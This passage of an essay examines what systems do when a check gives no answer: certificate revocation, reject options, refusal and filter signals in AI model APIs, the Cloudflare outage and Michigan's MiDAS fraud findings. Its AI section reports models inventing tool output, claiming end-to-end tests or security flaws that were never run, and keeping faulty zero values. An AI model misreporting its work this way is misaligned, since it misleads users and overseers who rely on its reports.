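The outcome changes if the failed rule is a permission. Suppose the third rule instead permits any purchase that a manager has marked as urgent, and the lookup of that mark fails. The rule returns Indeterminate{P}, and deny-overrides reaches its fifth step and returns Permit. By Kleene's principle, the failure makes no difference, because the rule could only have added a second permission. If there were only one kind of Indeterminate, the method would have to treat this harmless failure like the failed account check.

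The standard requires the decision point to leave this extra detail out of its final response and return a plain Indeterminate, so a gate cannot distinguish a failed prohibition from a failed permission. The detail would be particularly useful to a permit-biased gate, which lets the request through in both cases.

### When browsers got no answer

Web browsers have dealt with missing answers for many years. A secure website presents a certificate that ties its name to a cryptographic key. A certificate authority, an organisation that browsers trust, signs the certificate. If a thief copies the site's secret key, the authority can revoke the certificate, but the certificate itself still looks valid until it expires, which in 2014 was typically several years after issue.

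The Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP) let a browser ask the certificate authority about a certificate while the page loaded. The reply was "good", "revoked" or "unknown", where "unknown" meant that the authority's server did not recognise the certificate. Getting no reply was a fourth case, in which the browser could either reject the certificate (hard-fail, or failing closed) or accept it (soft-fail, or failing open).

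Browsers commonly chose soft-fail. Adam Langley, who worked on Google's browser Chrome, gave the reasons in ImperialViolet's *No, don't enable revocation checking* (2014). Connections to OCSP servers sometimes fail even when there is no attack. Hotel networks often show a secure login page while blocking everything else, including the OCSP server needed to check that page's certificate. If every browser used hard-fail, an attacker could take down many websites at once by flooding one certificate authority's OCSP server with traffic.

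Langley also sharply criticized soft-fail. To use a stolen key, an attacker normally has to intercept the victim's traffic, and someone in that position can usually block the OCSP request too, like the thief who slows down the firm's server. In ImperialViolet's *Revocation checking and Chrome's CRL* (2012), he compared the check to "a seat-belt that snaps when you crash", which is worthless even if it works 99% of the time. The checks were also slow, taking a median of about 300 milliseconds and a mean of nearly a second.

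A reply that does arrive can be out of date. OCSP replies were generally valid for several days, and a website could attach one to its certificate to save the browser a request. An attacker could therefore store a "good" reply from before the certificate's revocation and present it until it expired.

Others wanted browsers to fail closed. *Why hasn't revocation been fixed?*, from the software company GRC, recommended turning on Firefox's hard-fail option and reported never having had a problem with it. This is evidence that hard-fail was workable for one organisation. It doesn't address Langley's worry about attacks on OCSP servers, because those attacks would become worthwhile only if most browsers depended on the servers.

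Soft-fail has some value when the attacker does not control the network. Langley's example is an attacker who e-mails someone a signed program. The attacker usually cannot also block the recipient's OCSP request, so the check makes the attack considerably harder.

### From live questions to lists

In 2012 Langley announced that Chrome planned to stop checking revocation online in most cases and would instead send browsers a list of revoked certificates through its update system. An attacker can defeat an OCSP check by blocking it only during the attack, but defeating the list requires blocking every update from the moment of revocation. ImperialViolet (2014) paraphrases a similar argument that GRC made for ordinary revocation lists, which is that a browser that downloaded a list before the attack is still protected during it if the stolen certificate was already on the list.

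Chrome's list was short. Most revocations are administrative, such as when a site replaces a certificate without any sign of theft. Chrome's developers hoped that authorities would label the important ones, but by 2014 that had mostly not happened. A complete set of lists would have taken 2 to 3 gigabytes, according to the security researcher Scott Helme in *CRLite finally a fix for broken revocation*. His article presents a newer design meant to avoid all the problems of size, privacy, speed and soft-fail.

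Another proposal, Must-Staple, kept OCSP but made it fail closed. A mark in the certificate required the website to attach a recent OCSP reply and the browser to reject the connection without one. According to Helme's *Let's Encrypt to end OCSP support in 2025*, Must-Staple never became popular because a website would go down whenever the certificate authority's server did.

Let's Encrypt, a certificate authority, switched off its OCSP service on 6 August 2025 and now publishes revocations only as lists, so a browser checking one of its certificates in 2026 has no live service to query. The main reason was privacy rather than soft-fail, according to Aas (2025) in *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life*, since each request revealed to the authority which website somebody was visiting. Let's Encrypt's *Ending OCSP* adds that the law could force an authority to keep such records, and that the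 service took considerable resources every year. heise online's *Schedule published* notes that the servers of certificate authorities in general had a reputation for being overloaded and unstable.

A browser with a list on the device no longer has to wait for a reply, but it faces other kinds of unknown. The list may be several days old. If it is incomplete, like Chrome's, a certificate missing from it may be valid, or it may be revoked but left out. For large-scale use, Langley preferred certificates that last only a few days. Such a certificate works as a lease, which expires unless someone renews it. The browser then needs only a correct clock, though a thief can use a stolen key until the certificate expires.

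## Do AI systems report that they do not know, or that a check did not run?

A fraud model produces a score for every payment, including payments unlike any it has processed before. It cannot reply "unknown", as a certificate authority's server could, unless its developer adds a reject option, which lets the model abstain from deciding a case.

### When declining is cheaper than deciding

C. K. Chow, who studied machines that recognise printed characters, worked out when such a machine should decline. Let a correct decision cost nothing, a wrong one cost 1 and declining cost d. If the most probable answer has probability p, giving that answer costs 1 − p on average. Declining is cheaper when 1 − p is greater than d, so Chow's rule is

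decline if p < 1 − d.

Suppose a wrong decision about a supplier costs the engineering firm $100 on average, and an employee's review costs $10. Then d = 0.1, and the model should decline whenever its highest probability is below 0.9. If the model gives a probability of 0.95 that the supplier is genuine, deciding costs $5 on average, which is less than the review. At 0.8, deciding costs $20 on average, so the review is better.

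The rule assumes that all errors cost the same, which is rarely true of payments. If paying a fake supplier costs $900 and refusing a genuine one costs $20, the same reasoning gives two thresholds. The firm should pay if the probability that the supplier is genuine is above 98.9%, refuse if it is below 50%, and have an employee review everything in between.

All of this requires the model's probabilities to be calibrated. For example, it should be right in 95% of the cases to which it gives a probability of 0.95. If it is right in only 80% of them, the model still decides these cases under Chow's rule, and every 1,000 produce 200 errors costing $20,000, when reviewing them all would have cost $10,000. The firm can check calibration by grouping past decisions by probability and counting the errors in each group, but the results may no longer hold when thieves change their methods.

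Calibration alone doesn't make a model useful. If 90% of suppliers are genuine, a model that gives every supplier a probability of 0.9 is perfectly calibrated, but it can't help the firm choose which ones to review.

A higher threshold means fewer errors but also fewer decisions. Take 1,000 invented cases from a calibrated model, of which 500 have a probability of 0.99, 200 have 0.95, 200 have 0.85 and 100 have 0.60:

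| The model declines below | Cases it decides | Errors | Error rate among decided cases | Cost of errors and reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No threshold | 1,000 | 85 | 8.5% | $8,500 |
| 0.80 | 900 | 45 | 5.0% | $5,500 |
| 0.90 | 700 | 15 | 2.1% | $4,500 |
| 0.97 | 500 | 5 | 1.0% | $5,500 |

The total cost is lowest at a threshold of 0.90, as Chow's rule predicts. The strictest threshold has the lowest error rate, but it leaves half the cases to employees. The $10 for a review also has to cover the employees' mistakes.

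### How often language models decline

Chow's rule is harder to apply to a language model because the model computes probabilities for the next piece of text, not for the truth of a statement. A sentence may have a low probability only because the model could have worded it differently. Developers can ask the model to state its confidence, but they then have to test whether that figure is calibrated. People who tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on chemistry found that it presented quantities with the same confidence whether it had sourced, interpolated or invented them. The testers had to derive the quantities again to tell them apart.

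Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers two versions of one language model. Mythos 5 went to selected partners in June 2026, and Claude Fable 5, the version for general use, has additional safeguards. Anthropic trains its models to decline to answer when they are not confident. It tested them on four sets of factual questions, without web search or other tools, and graded each response as correct, incorrect or an abstention. It then calculated a net score by subtracting the number of incorrect answers from the number of correct ones.

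A scoring method of this kind contains its own value of d. If a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1 and an abstention earns 0, answering earns 2p − 1 points on average. This is positive whenever p is above 0.5, so the net score rewards a model for answering at 51% confidence. Plain accuracy rewards every guess. To match the firm's threshold of 0.9, a wrong answer would have to lose 9 points. An invented comparison over 100 questions shows how much this matters:

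| | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Net score | Cost if d = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70 | 30 | 0 | 40 | 30 |
| Model B | 45 | 5 | 50 | 40 | 10 |

The two models have the same net score. Model A has much higher accuracy but would cost the firm three times as much.

Anthropic's own models differ in a similar way. Mythos 5 had a higher net score than the older Claude Opus 4.8 on all four sets because it answered more questions correctly. Opus 4.8 had improved on earlier models mainly by abstaining, and it still gave the fewest wrong answers on three of the four sets. The testing firm Artificial Analysis found the same tendency in Fable 5. *Behold Mythos!* reports that the model ranked first for accuracy on the firm's test of factual recall but 15th on a measure of how often models give a wrong answer instead of admitting ignorance. Mythos 5.1, the successor to Mythos 5, abstains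 even less often. Anthropic reports that it gives more correct and more incorrect answers than Mythos 5 and has a slightly lower net score.

These models recall more facts than their predecessors, but they are no more likely to decline to answer. The results cover one company's models answering from memory, whereas a supplier check would normally give the model documents or a search tool. Tools do not remove the problem. Anthropic asked its models for the exact command to run a program that was absent from their training data. Without tools, Mythos 5 reported in every case that it did not know. When a user supplied a colleague's slightly wrong example and the model had tools to check it, Mythos 5 was more likely than Opus 4.8 to run the command first and correct itself afterwards. If the command makes a payment or deletes a file, the correction comes after the commit point.

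### Reports of checks that never ran

A model can also give an answer that depends on a check it never made. Suppose the firm tells its purchasing agent to look up each supplier's bank account, but the lookup tool is disconnected. The agent should report that it has no such tool, but it could write that the account is in order.

Anthropic tested this with 500 prompts that asked a model to run code, read a file or query a database when it had no tool for doing so. Another 500 prompts referred to something that was missing, such as an attachment that nobody had attached. The figures are the shares of prompts for which the model did not make anything up:

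| Model | Missing tool | Missing attachment or other material |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 89% | 92% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 85% | 94% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 95% | 91% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 87% | 82% |

Mythos 5 invented a tool's output for about 65 of the 500 prompts in the first set. Anthropic built that set from prompts that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had failed, so the rate in ordinary use is probably lower. The models' ranking is still informative because it matches their ranking on the factual questions. Mythos 5 tends to attempt an answer where Opus 4.8 would decline.

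Anthropic also describes cases from within the company. In one, Claude reported that it had tested its work from end to end when it had not. In another, it concluded that it had found a security flaw, based on a test it never ran.

Anthropic gave its models a small program that computed the average age of 42 users, two of whom had no recorded age. The program counted both as zero years old, much as Citigroup's software used −1 for a missing price. Opus 4.8 corrected the calculation and explained the change. Mythos 5 mentioned the two zeros and their effect on the result, but called them a convention and kept them. A person who read its whole reply would have learned of the problem, but a program that extracted only the average would have received a wrong number.

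A model's statement that it has checked a supplier is weak evidence that the check took place. If the agent's calls go through a gateway, the gateway's log is better evidence because it records any lookup, its time and the bank's reply, and has no entry if no lookup ran.

### Signals that the text does not contain

Model providers return the generated text inside a larger response, which has separate fields describing how the model finished. The response also has an HTTP status code, a number that web servers use to report the outcome of a request. A status of 200 means that the server handled the request successfully, but the model may not have answered the question.

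Suppose the firm's payment program asks a language model to list any objections to a supplier, and pays if it finds none in the text. At least five different failures would then lead to a payment:

| What happened | Text that the program receives | Where the problem is visible |
|---|---|---|
| The provider refused the request | None | The field for the stop reason |
| The reply reached its length limit | The opening of an analysis, cut off before the objection | The field for the stop reason |
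| A content filter removed the reply | None, or only part of it | The field for the stop reason |
| The model used the wrong format | An objection in a form the program cannot read | Nowhere, unless the program checks the format |
| The bank lookup returned an error | A fluent statement that the account is in order | The log of the lookup tool |

The first row follows the November 2026 version of *Refusals and fallback*, Anthropic's guide for developers. Safety classifiers, which are separate AI systems that screen requests, can decline a request to several Anthropic models. The caller then receives status 200, a stop reason of "refusal" and often no text. Another field gives the category, such as "cyber" or "bio", but stays empty when a refusal fits no category. Harmless requests can also trigger the classifiers. *Claude Fable 5.1*, AWS's documentation for a later model, advises customers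 to handle refusals as a primary response path because that model refuses much more often than earlier ones.

A refusal can also arrive partway through a reply. Anthropic tells developers to discard the partial text when this happens, but that doesn't undo what an agent has already done. LatchBio, a biology software company, tested Fable 5.1 on data analysis and found that most refusals on several of its benchmarks came after the work had begun. These runs had produced a median of about 1,900 tokens (short pieces of text) and executed a median of four commands before the refusal.

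Software can rename a signal before it reaches the program that acts on it. According to the UK's AI Security Institute, its testing tool Inspect changes Anthropic's stop reason "refusal" to "content_filter". Microsoft also uses that name for output that its filter has removed. A monitoring program that looks for "refusal" only in the stop reason would therefore count no refusals in Inspect's results, although a separate details field still contains the word.

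A reply in the wrong format can be just as misleading. Suppose a program expects a field called "approved" with the logical value false, but the model writes the word "false" in quotation marks. In the programming language Python, any text that isn't empty counts as true in a simple test, so a program that doesn't check the format would read the refusal as an approval. The developer can avoid this by rejecting any reply that doesn't have exactly the expected format.

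An abstention usually has no status field. If a model writes "I cannot tell whether this supplier is genuine", it has completed its reply normally, and a program that searches the text for "genuine" will find a match. The firm can instead require one of three fixed values, "genuine", "not genuine" or "unknown", which makes the abstention a state signal. This fixes the format, but the model must still choose "unknown" when it cannot tell.

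### When the content filter does not run

Microsoft's service for running language models includes a content filter, a group of classifiers that check prompts and replies for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. If the filter rejects a prompt, the caller receives an error with status 400. If it rejects a reply, the caller receives status 200 with the stop reason "content_filter".

If the filter is down or too slow, the request still completes without filtering, and the caller receives the model's text with status 200. The only sign of the failure is an error message stating that the contents are not filtered, inside a field called "content_filter_result". In Microsoft's example, the stop reason is "length", which is also the stop reason for a filtered reply that reaches its length limit. This description comes from a November 2025 version of Microsoft's documentation. Microsoft's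 *Content filtering*, an older version available in October 2024, has the same wording.

The filter therefore fails open, and a program can easily overlook the failure. In the older version's examples, the normal results for a reply are in a field called "content_filter_results", with an "s" at the end, while the failure message is in the field without it. Some versions of the interface add no filter details at all when a reply passes. Two programs that ask different questions about the same response can therefore reach different conclusions:

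| What the filter did | Filter details in the response | Did the filter flag anything? | Did every category pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checked the reply and passed it | A result for each category | No | Yes |
| Checked the reply and passed it, with details switched off | None | No | No evidence |
| Did not run | An error message | No | No evidence |

A program that checks only whether the filter flagged anything gets the same result in all three rows and will show the unchecked text. A program that requires a pass in every category will catch the failure, provided the developer uses a version of the interface that returns the details. The same approach works for other checks. The gate should require evidence that the check ran and passed, because a broken check also flags nothing.

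A service that streams a reply sends it in pieces as the model writes it. Microsoft's filter can stop a stream when it detects harmful content, but by then the user has received the earlier pieces. A program that acts on each piece as it arrives may have passed its commit point before the stop reason appears.

### When a different model answers

A complete, correctly formatted and error-free response can still come from a model that the caller did not choose. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, its classifiers diverted requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to the weaker Opus 4.8, along with suspected distillation (using a model's output to train a competing one). Anthropic estimated that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions and promised to tell users each time.

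How the caller learns of a diversion depends on the product. According to the system card, as Anthropic revised it two days after the launch, the web, desktop and mobile apps automatically switch to an Opus model and notify the user. The API returns a refusal with a reason by default, but a developer can choose to have another model answer instead. Some other Claude products always switch models and record a session event.

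*Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article on independent tests of the model, reports that the coding tool Claude Code logged the switch between models as a session event, separately from the answer. Such an event is easy to miss, and testers had to search the logs to find out which model had done which task.

Developers who choose automatic switching have several fields to read, and no single one is enough. Anthropic describes these cases:

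| Case | Model named in the response | Marker in the content where models changed | Record of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The requested model answers | Requested model | None | Requested model only |
| It declines before writing anything | Second model | At the start | Both models |
| It declines partway through a stream | Requested model at first, because the stream has already begun | At the point of change | Both models |
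| A later turn goes straight to the second model | Second model | None | Second model only |

The last case arises because the service keeps a record for about an hour of which model took over a conversation. It sends later turns directly to that model, and those turns have no marker because no model has declined them. A program that checks only for the marker would wrongly indicate that the requested model had resumed answering. A program that reads only the model's name at the start of a stream would miss a change partway through.

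If the second model is overloaded, the caller gets the original refusal, so the same request can have different outcomes depending on traffic. In the June version of Anthropic's guide, the marker gave only the names of the two models, but in the November version it also gives the category of the refusal.

Independent test results depended heavily on how testers treated these signals. Vals AI, a company that tests models, gave Fable 5 a score of 93.18% on a set of graduate-level science questions when Opus 4.8 could answer the ones Fable 5 refused. When Vals AI counted refusals as failures, the score was 55.56%, and the model fell from second place to 94th. On another test, Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed alone, and the pass rate was 17.6% for tasks diverted to Opus 4.8. The diverted tasks may have been harder, so the models may not account for the whole difference.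 For the later Fable 5.1, Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives a score of 85.02% on a test of command-line work with help from other models, and 79.03% if tasks with such help count as failures.

A change of model also undermines a gate's calibration. If the firm has tested its threshold of 0.9 only on Fable 5's answers, it has no evidence that the threshold suits Opus 4.8. The payment program should check which model answered before it applies the threshold, and treat an untested model's confidence as unknown.

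### A weaker answer without a signal

Anthropic initially planned to send no signal for requests that involved building advanced AI models, such as designing the infrastructure to train them. According to the original system card, quoted in Willison (2026), Fable 5 would still answer these requests, but with safeguards that limited its effectiveness and were "not visible to the user". These safeguards included changing the user's prompt and adjusting the model's internal workings. Anthropic expected them to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

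A caller would have received a normal-looking answer from the model it had asked for, with no field in the response to show that the answer was deliberately weak. Downstream code can't recover a signal that the provider doesn't send. The low percentage wouldn't have helped someone working in the affected area much, because any poor answer might have been one of the three in 10,000.

Anthropic defended the restriction as a way to avoid helping the developers most willing to break its terms. Secrecy could have made the restriction more effective, since a visible refusal shows people where the limit is. XACML lets a decision point withhold its list of missing facts for a similar reason, but the gate still receives an Indeterminate result, whereas Fable 5's users would have received no such signal.

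*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that researchers and developers protested within hours of the launch. Critics argued that a tool should either do what its user asks or tell the user that it won't. Anthropic apologised the next day, saying it had "made the wrong tradeoff", and made the restriction visible. Requests of this kind now lead to a refusal or a switch to another model, as other restricted requests do, and the programming interface has a category for them, "frontier_llm".

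## What should a downstream system do when the state is unknown?

When a provider makes its refusals visible, a payment program can at least detect that it has no answer about a supplier. It still has to do something with the payment, and it has four choices:

- let the payment through
- refuse it
- hold it until an answer arrives
- fall back on something that still works, such as a simpler rule ("pay approved suppliers up to $200") or the last good state, for example yesterday's list of approved suppliers

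A hold only postpones the choice, because someone has to decide what happens when it expires. A fallback allows or blocks based on poorer information. It can wrongly allow or wrongly block, but it is often better than treating every unknown case the same way.

### The cost of each mistake

Let p be the probability that an action is harmful, given that its state is unknown. H is the harm it would then do, and B is the cost of blocking a harmless action. Letting the action through costs pH on average and refusing it costs (1 − p)B, so without a hold or a fallback the gate should let it through only if

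pH < (1 − p)B, which is the same as p < B / (B + H).

Suppose the engineering firm's server doesn't respond in time to a payment request for a $900 camera. The firm's rule would decline 2% of such requests, and we assume for simplicity that all of those are fraudulent. A wrong refusal costs $20 in wasted time. Approving the payment then costs $18 on average and refusing it costs $19.60, so the firm should narrowly prefer to approve. The case for approving a $9 cable is much stronger. With these figures, the firm should approve unanswered requests up to $980 and decline larger ones, so a simple limit on the amount is better than one preset for all requests. If 5% of the requests are fraudulent, the limit falls to $380.

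Suppose a nurse requests an antibiotic from a hospital's dispensing cabinet while the software that checks for allergies is down. The patient has a 1% chance of being allergic, and a severe reaction counts as 500 points of harm. A missed dose counts as 1 point if the infection is mild and 100 if the patient has sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. A pharmacist could check the patient's file within 20 minutes, so the harm from holding the order is whatever harm that delay causes. All the figures are invented.

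| Case | p | H | B | Let through | Refuse | Hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $900 camera | 2% | $900 | $20 | $18.00 | $19.60 | No time |
| $9 cable | 2% | $9 | $20 | $0.18 | $19.60 | No time |
| Antibiotic, mild infection | 1% | 500 | 1 | 5 | 0.99 | 0.1 |
| Antibiotic, sepsis | 1% | 500 | 100 | 5 | 99 | 20 |

The drug, the allergy risk and the broken check are the same in the last two rows, but the cabinet should hold the order in one and release it in the other. If the cabinet's software has no information about the diagnosis, it cannot tell the two cases apart, so the nurse needs a way to open the cabinet in an emergency, perhaps after asking the patient about allergies.

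The hardest number to find is p, the probability of harm among the cases in which the check failed, and these cases may differ from the rest. If the fraud check tends to crash on foreign addresses, and foreign orders are riskier, p is higher than the firm's overall fraud rate. If a thief can slow the server down, p may be much higher. If p is 10%, approving the camera costs $90 on average and refusing it costs $18. The firm can estimate p for timeouts by letting the late checks finish and counting how many would have led to a decline.

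### When unknowns arrive in bursts

The firm's server misses the deadline for 1,000 of its million requests a year, or about three a day. If each of those requests is for $900, approving them all costs $18,000 a year and refusing them all costs $19,600. Suppose instead that all 1,000 arrive on one afternoon, while the server is down. The formula treats each request separately, so it would give the same totals with the same inputs, but the inputs have changed.

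The average cost of a wrong refusal, B, is larger when every card fails for hours. An employee whose card fails once can try again a minute later, but in a long outage the second attempt fails too, and people get stuck at hotel desks and petrol stations. If B rises to $100, refusing everything costs $98,000.

p may also be larger, because thieves who notice that the firm's cards work without a check will use them while they can. If they add 200 fraudulent payments of $900, approving everything costs $198,000. Holding doesn't scale either. A reviewer who needs ten minutes per payment would take 167 hours to clear the first 1,000, and most holds would expire.

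The timeouts in a burst also share a cause, so the errors no longer average out. At a fraud rate of 2%, 1,000 unrelated timeouts will rarely include fewer than 10 or more than 30 fraudulent requests. If an attacker caused the timeouts, most of the requests could be fraudulent.

The firm can limit both kinds of loss by using a fallback with a budget. For example, it could approve unanswered requests under $100 until they add up to $20,000, then decline the rest. Most employees could still buy lunch or fuel, and thieves could take at most $20,000. The firm has to choose the budget in advance because nobody will have time to work it out during the outage.

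### Cloudflare's outage of 18 November 2025

Cloudflare carries web traffic between visitors and its customers' websites. Its Bot Management service uses a machine-learning model to score each request, and customers use the scores in rules that block automated visitors. On 18 November 2025 this service caused Cloudflare's worst outage since 2019. The company's chief executive described the outage in detail the same day in *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (Prince, 2025).

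The model needs a file that lists its features, the traits of a request that it uses to make a prediction. Cloudflare generates a new file every five minutes and sends it to its whole network, because bots change tactics quickly. The program that builds the file gets a list of columns from a database. At 11:05 UTC, engineers changed the database's permissions so that accounts could also see the underlying copies of its tables. The program's query didn't specify which database to search, so it began to return duplicate columns.

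The bot software normally used about 60 features and had a limit of 200 because it reserved memory for them in advance. The new file exceeded that limit. Prince writes that the number of rows more than doubled, but doubling 60 gives only 120, so either the increase was much larger or the file normally lists more than the features in use.

Cloudflare was moving its customers from an old proxy, the software that passes requests along, to a new one. The two handled the bad file differently, and other services that lost something they depended on behaved differently again:

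| Part of the network | What it did during the outage | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| New proxy | Crashed on the file and returned errors | Visitors got an error page instead of the website |
| Old proxy | Gave all traffic a score of zero | Customers' rules against bots blocked real visitors |
| Access, which checks logins to customers' applications | Refused most new logins and kept existing sessions | Nobody whose login failed reached an application |
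| E-mail security | Continued without one source of data about senders | Spam detection became less accurate, with no critical effect |

The zero on the old proxy, like the −1 in Citigroup's order software, was a number used in place of an unknown. The model had not scored the traffic, but rules that blocked low scores treated every visitor as a bot. Customers who didn't use the scores in their rules noticed nothing. The new proxy's failure was easier to see, but customers could not keep their sites online by switching off a rule.

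The cause was hard to find because the database cluster received the change gradually. Every five minutes the program produced either a good or a bad file, depending on which part of the cluster answered, so the network kept recovering and failing. Engineers suspected an attack, and their suspicion grew when Cloudflare's status page, which another company hosts, happened to go down at the same time.

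| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:05 | Engineers change the database permissions |
| 11:20 or 11:28 | Errors begin (Prince's text and timeline differ) |
| 11:31 | An automated test detects the problem |
| 11:35 | Staff open an incident call and look for the fault in a storage service |
| 13:05 | Engineers move the storage service and Access to an older version of the proxy, which reduces the errors |
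| 13:37 | They concentrate on restoring an earlier feature file |
| 14:24 | They stop the production of new files |
| 14:30 | A good file reaches the network and most traffic recovers |
| 17:06 | All services are back to normal |

Cloudflare fixed the problem by restoring an earlier file. The software could have done this by itself within seconds, but Cloudflare had no rule for returning to the last good state. Customers also had difficulty applying workarounds, because logging in to Cloudflare's control panel required Turnstile, its test for telling people from bots, and Turnstile was down too.

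### Passing traffic without a score

Cloudflare (2025) announced on 5 December that if a configuration file is corrupt or too large, its software will log the error and then either return to a known good state or pass traffic without scoring it. The use of a kill switch had just set off a second, shorter outage. Some services would probably let customers choose between failing open and failing closed.

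Two weeks later, Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) identified two points where such a default would probably have spared customers the November outage. The program that reads the feature file could have fallen back on validated defaults, losing some recent tuning. If the whole bot module still failed, the proxy could have let requests through with a "passable classification".

Most websites lose less by allowing unknown visitors than by blocking them. One unwanted bot reading a news article does little harm, while a blocked reader is a real loss, and in November the alternative was to block nearly everyone at once. Using an old feature file is even better than having no score, since a model that is an hour out of date will still recognise most bots.

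For some pages, though, H is much larger. A bank may use the score to stop programs that try stolen passwords, and a ticket seller may use it to stop resellers from buying all the tickets within minutes. Langley's objection to soft-fail in browsers applies here too. It is weaker in Cloudflare's case because the company generates the file itself and no attacker caused the November failure, but attackers could still exploit a failure they didn't cause.

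A silent failure can also last longer. In November an automated test caught the errors within minutes, whereas a bot filter that passes everything might go unnoticed for days unless someone acts on the logged error. The "passable classification" also hides the failure, because it replaces a zero that means "bot" with an invented value that means "probably human". A customer's rules still cannot detect that no score exists. A separate value for "not scored" would let the news site admit the request and the bank ask for a second proof of identity. Letting customers choose seems the strongest part of Cloudflare's plan, because only the customer has a good estimate of H and B.

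In a 2026 update, Cloudflare reported that it had finished the work. Its software now falls back on the last good configuration where it can, an approach the company calls "fail stale". Where it can't, each product fails open or closed, depending on whether a reduced service is better than none. Bot Management would reject an unreadable file, keep the old one, and let traffic through only if the old one were missing too. Cloudflare also releases most configuration changes gradually and withdraws them automatically if errors rise. A similar bad file should therefore reach only a small percentage of traffic instead of causing unknowns worldwide.

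Stale files still need an age limit, after which the system alerts someone. The limit depends on how quickly the data changes. A list of known bots may be useful for days, but a list of people with access to a building can be wrong an hour after someone is dismissed.

### When silence counted as fraud

Missing answers in Michigan had a more personal cost. In October 2013 the state's unemployment agency introduced MiDAS, software that searched for fraud among people who had received benefits. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC*, a 2020 ruling in a lawsuit by five claimants, describes how it worked:

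1. MiDAS compared claims with the wages that employers reported and flagged discrepancies.
2. It sent the claimant a questionnaire, with a deadline of 10 days online or 14 days on paper.
3. If no reply came in time, the result was a finding that the claimant had intentionally misled the agency.
4. MiDAS demanded the overpaid benefits and a penalty of two to four times that amount.
5. If the claimant did not appeal within 30 days, the agency could take tax refunds and then part of the person's wages.

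The court called MiDAS "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence", since it followed fixed decision trees the agency had supplied. An agency could easily use the same design with a learned fraud model.

The third step turned an unknown into the most serious finding available. A missing reply could mean that the claimant was guilty or that the questionnaire had never reached anyone. Kristen Mendyk said that the agency had written to an address where she no longer lived. MiDAS recorded its findings against her at night, within seconds, and the state collected almost $6,000. Patti Jo Cahoo's questionnaire appeared in an online account in May 2014, though her benefits had ended in June 2013. She admitted deleting some of the agency's e-mails and received a penalty of $28,380 on top of $7,095 in benefits. In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* (Michigan Supreme Court, 2022), Teddy Broe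 similarly explained that he had stopped opening his account once his benefits ended. The agency took his tax refunds, then reversed its finding and returned the money.

A claimant's failure to reply was therefore weak evidence of fraud. Suppose that 20% of flagged claimants had committed fraud, and that 80% of them and 60% of the others failed to reply. Of those who did not reply, 25% would have committed fraud, only slightly more than the 20% among all flagged claimants. The new questionnaire also had no warning that not replying would lead to a finding of fraud, although a consulting company had advised the agency to redesign the form so that it didn't appear voluntary.

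Claimants who replied could still be found to have committed intentional fraud. Certain multiple-choice answers produced that finding even if the claimant indicated that the mistake was unintentional. MiDAS had no way to determine intent, so intent remained unknown in every case it decided.

The agency also lacked weekly wages, which it needed to determine benefits, because employers reported wages by quarter. It assumed that people earned the same amount every week. Suppose a woman earns $6,500 in the first five weeks of a quarter, then loses her job and claims benefits for the remaining eight. Averaged over 13 weeks, her wages are $500 a week, so she appears to have worked while claiming benefits. An interim review, in the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), found that the agency had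 averaged quarterly wages in 72% of the cases it reversed.

The final figures are in the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), which covers people who had not appealed:

| Who made the original finding | Cases | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| The computer | 40,195 | 85% |
| An investigator, after the computer opened the case | 22,589 | 44% |

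The often-quoted 93% error rate comes from an earlier state review that covered only some of the cases (Michigan Public, *State review*, 2016). In most of the reversed cases, claimants had still received more money than they were entitled to, but had not intended to commit fraud.

Investigators may have received different cases, so the table doesn't prove that they halved the error rate, but it shows that adding a person was not enough. The court noted that staff could make findings with the same decision trees, and an employee who follows a rule that silence means fraud will reach the same result as the software.

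Whether a default is cautious depends on which action the gate controls. The agency had already paid these benefits, so the action still to come was the seizure of a refund or wages. For that action, treating a lack of response as fraud meant failing open, although a finding of fraud looks like failing closed to someone protecting public funds. The 30-day appeal period worked as a hold, but if the person didn't respond then either, the penalty went ahead.

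Judges disagreed about how much protection that hold gave. In *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc.* (2023), a federal appeals court granted immunity to two of the agency's supervisors. It reasoned that the remaining claimants had received notices and a chance to appeal before they lost any money, and that no clearly established law required more. Michigan's Supreme Court had earlier allowed claimants to sue the state itself for damages.

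The agency switched off automatic fraud findings in August 2015. Staff now make every finding and, when necessary, contact the claimant or employer for more information. Michigan also passed a law against fraud findings based only on discrepancies detected by a computer.

### When stopping is not safe

Refusing a payment leaves the money where it is, but keeping a drug cabinet locked can leave a patient without treatment. Engineers use the term safe state for a condition in which a stopped system causes no unacceptable harm. Some systems don't always have one. An aircraft can't safely switch off its engines in flight, and a car that stops may be safe in a car park but not in the middle lane of a motorway.

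Developers of self-driving cars aim for a "minimal risk condition", which usually means stopping out of the way of traffic. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, points out that, despite the name, the definition requires a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, but doesn't require the remaining risk to be minimal.

Koopman reconstructed a crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 from reports that the robotaxi company Cruise had commissioned. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car with nobody inside. The times below count from the moment the Cruise car hit her:

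- **−0.78 seconds:** The pedestrian entered the car's lane. Immediate braking would have avoided the collision, but the car did not brake.
- **−0.3 seconds:** The software correctly classified her as a pedestrian for the last time.
- **0 seconds:** The car hit her at 18.6 mph, and its collision detector wrongly registered a side impact.
- **0.23 seconds:** The left front wheel ran over her.
- **1.78 seconds:** The car came to a stop.
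- **1.83 seconds:** It set off again to pull over, with the pedestrian underneath.
- **Within 5 seconds:** Remote staff in Arizona connected to the car, which was already moving.
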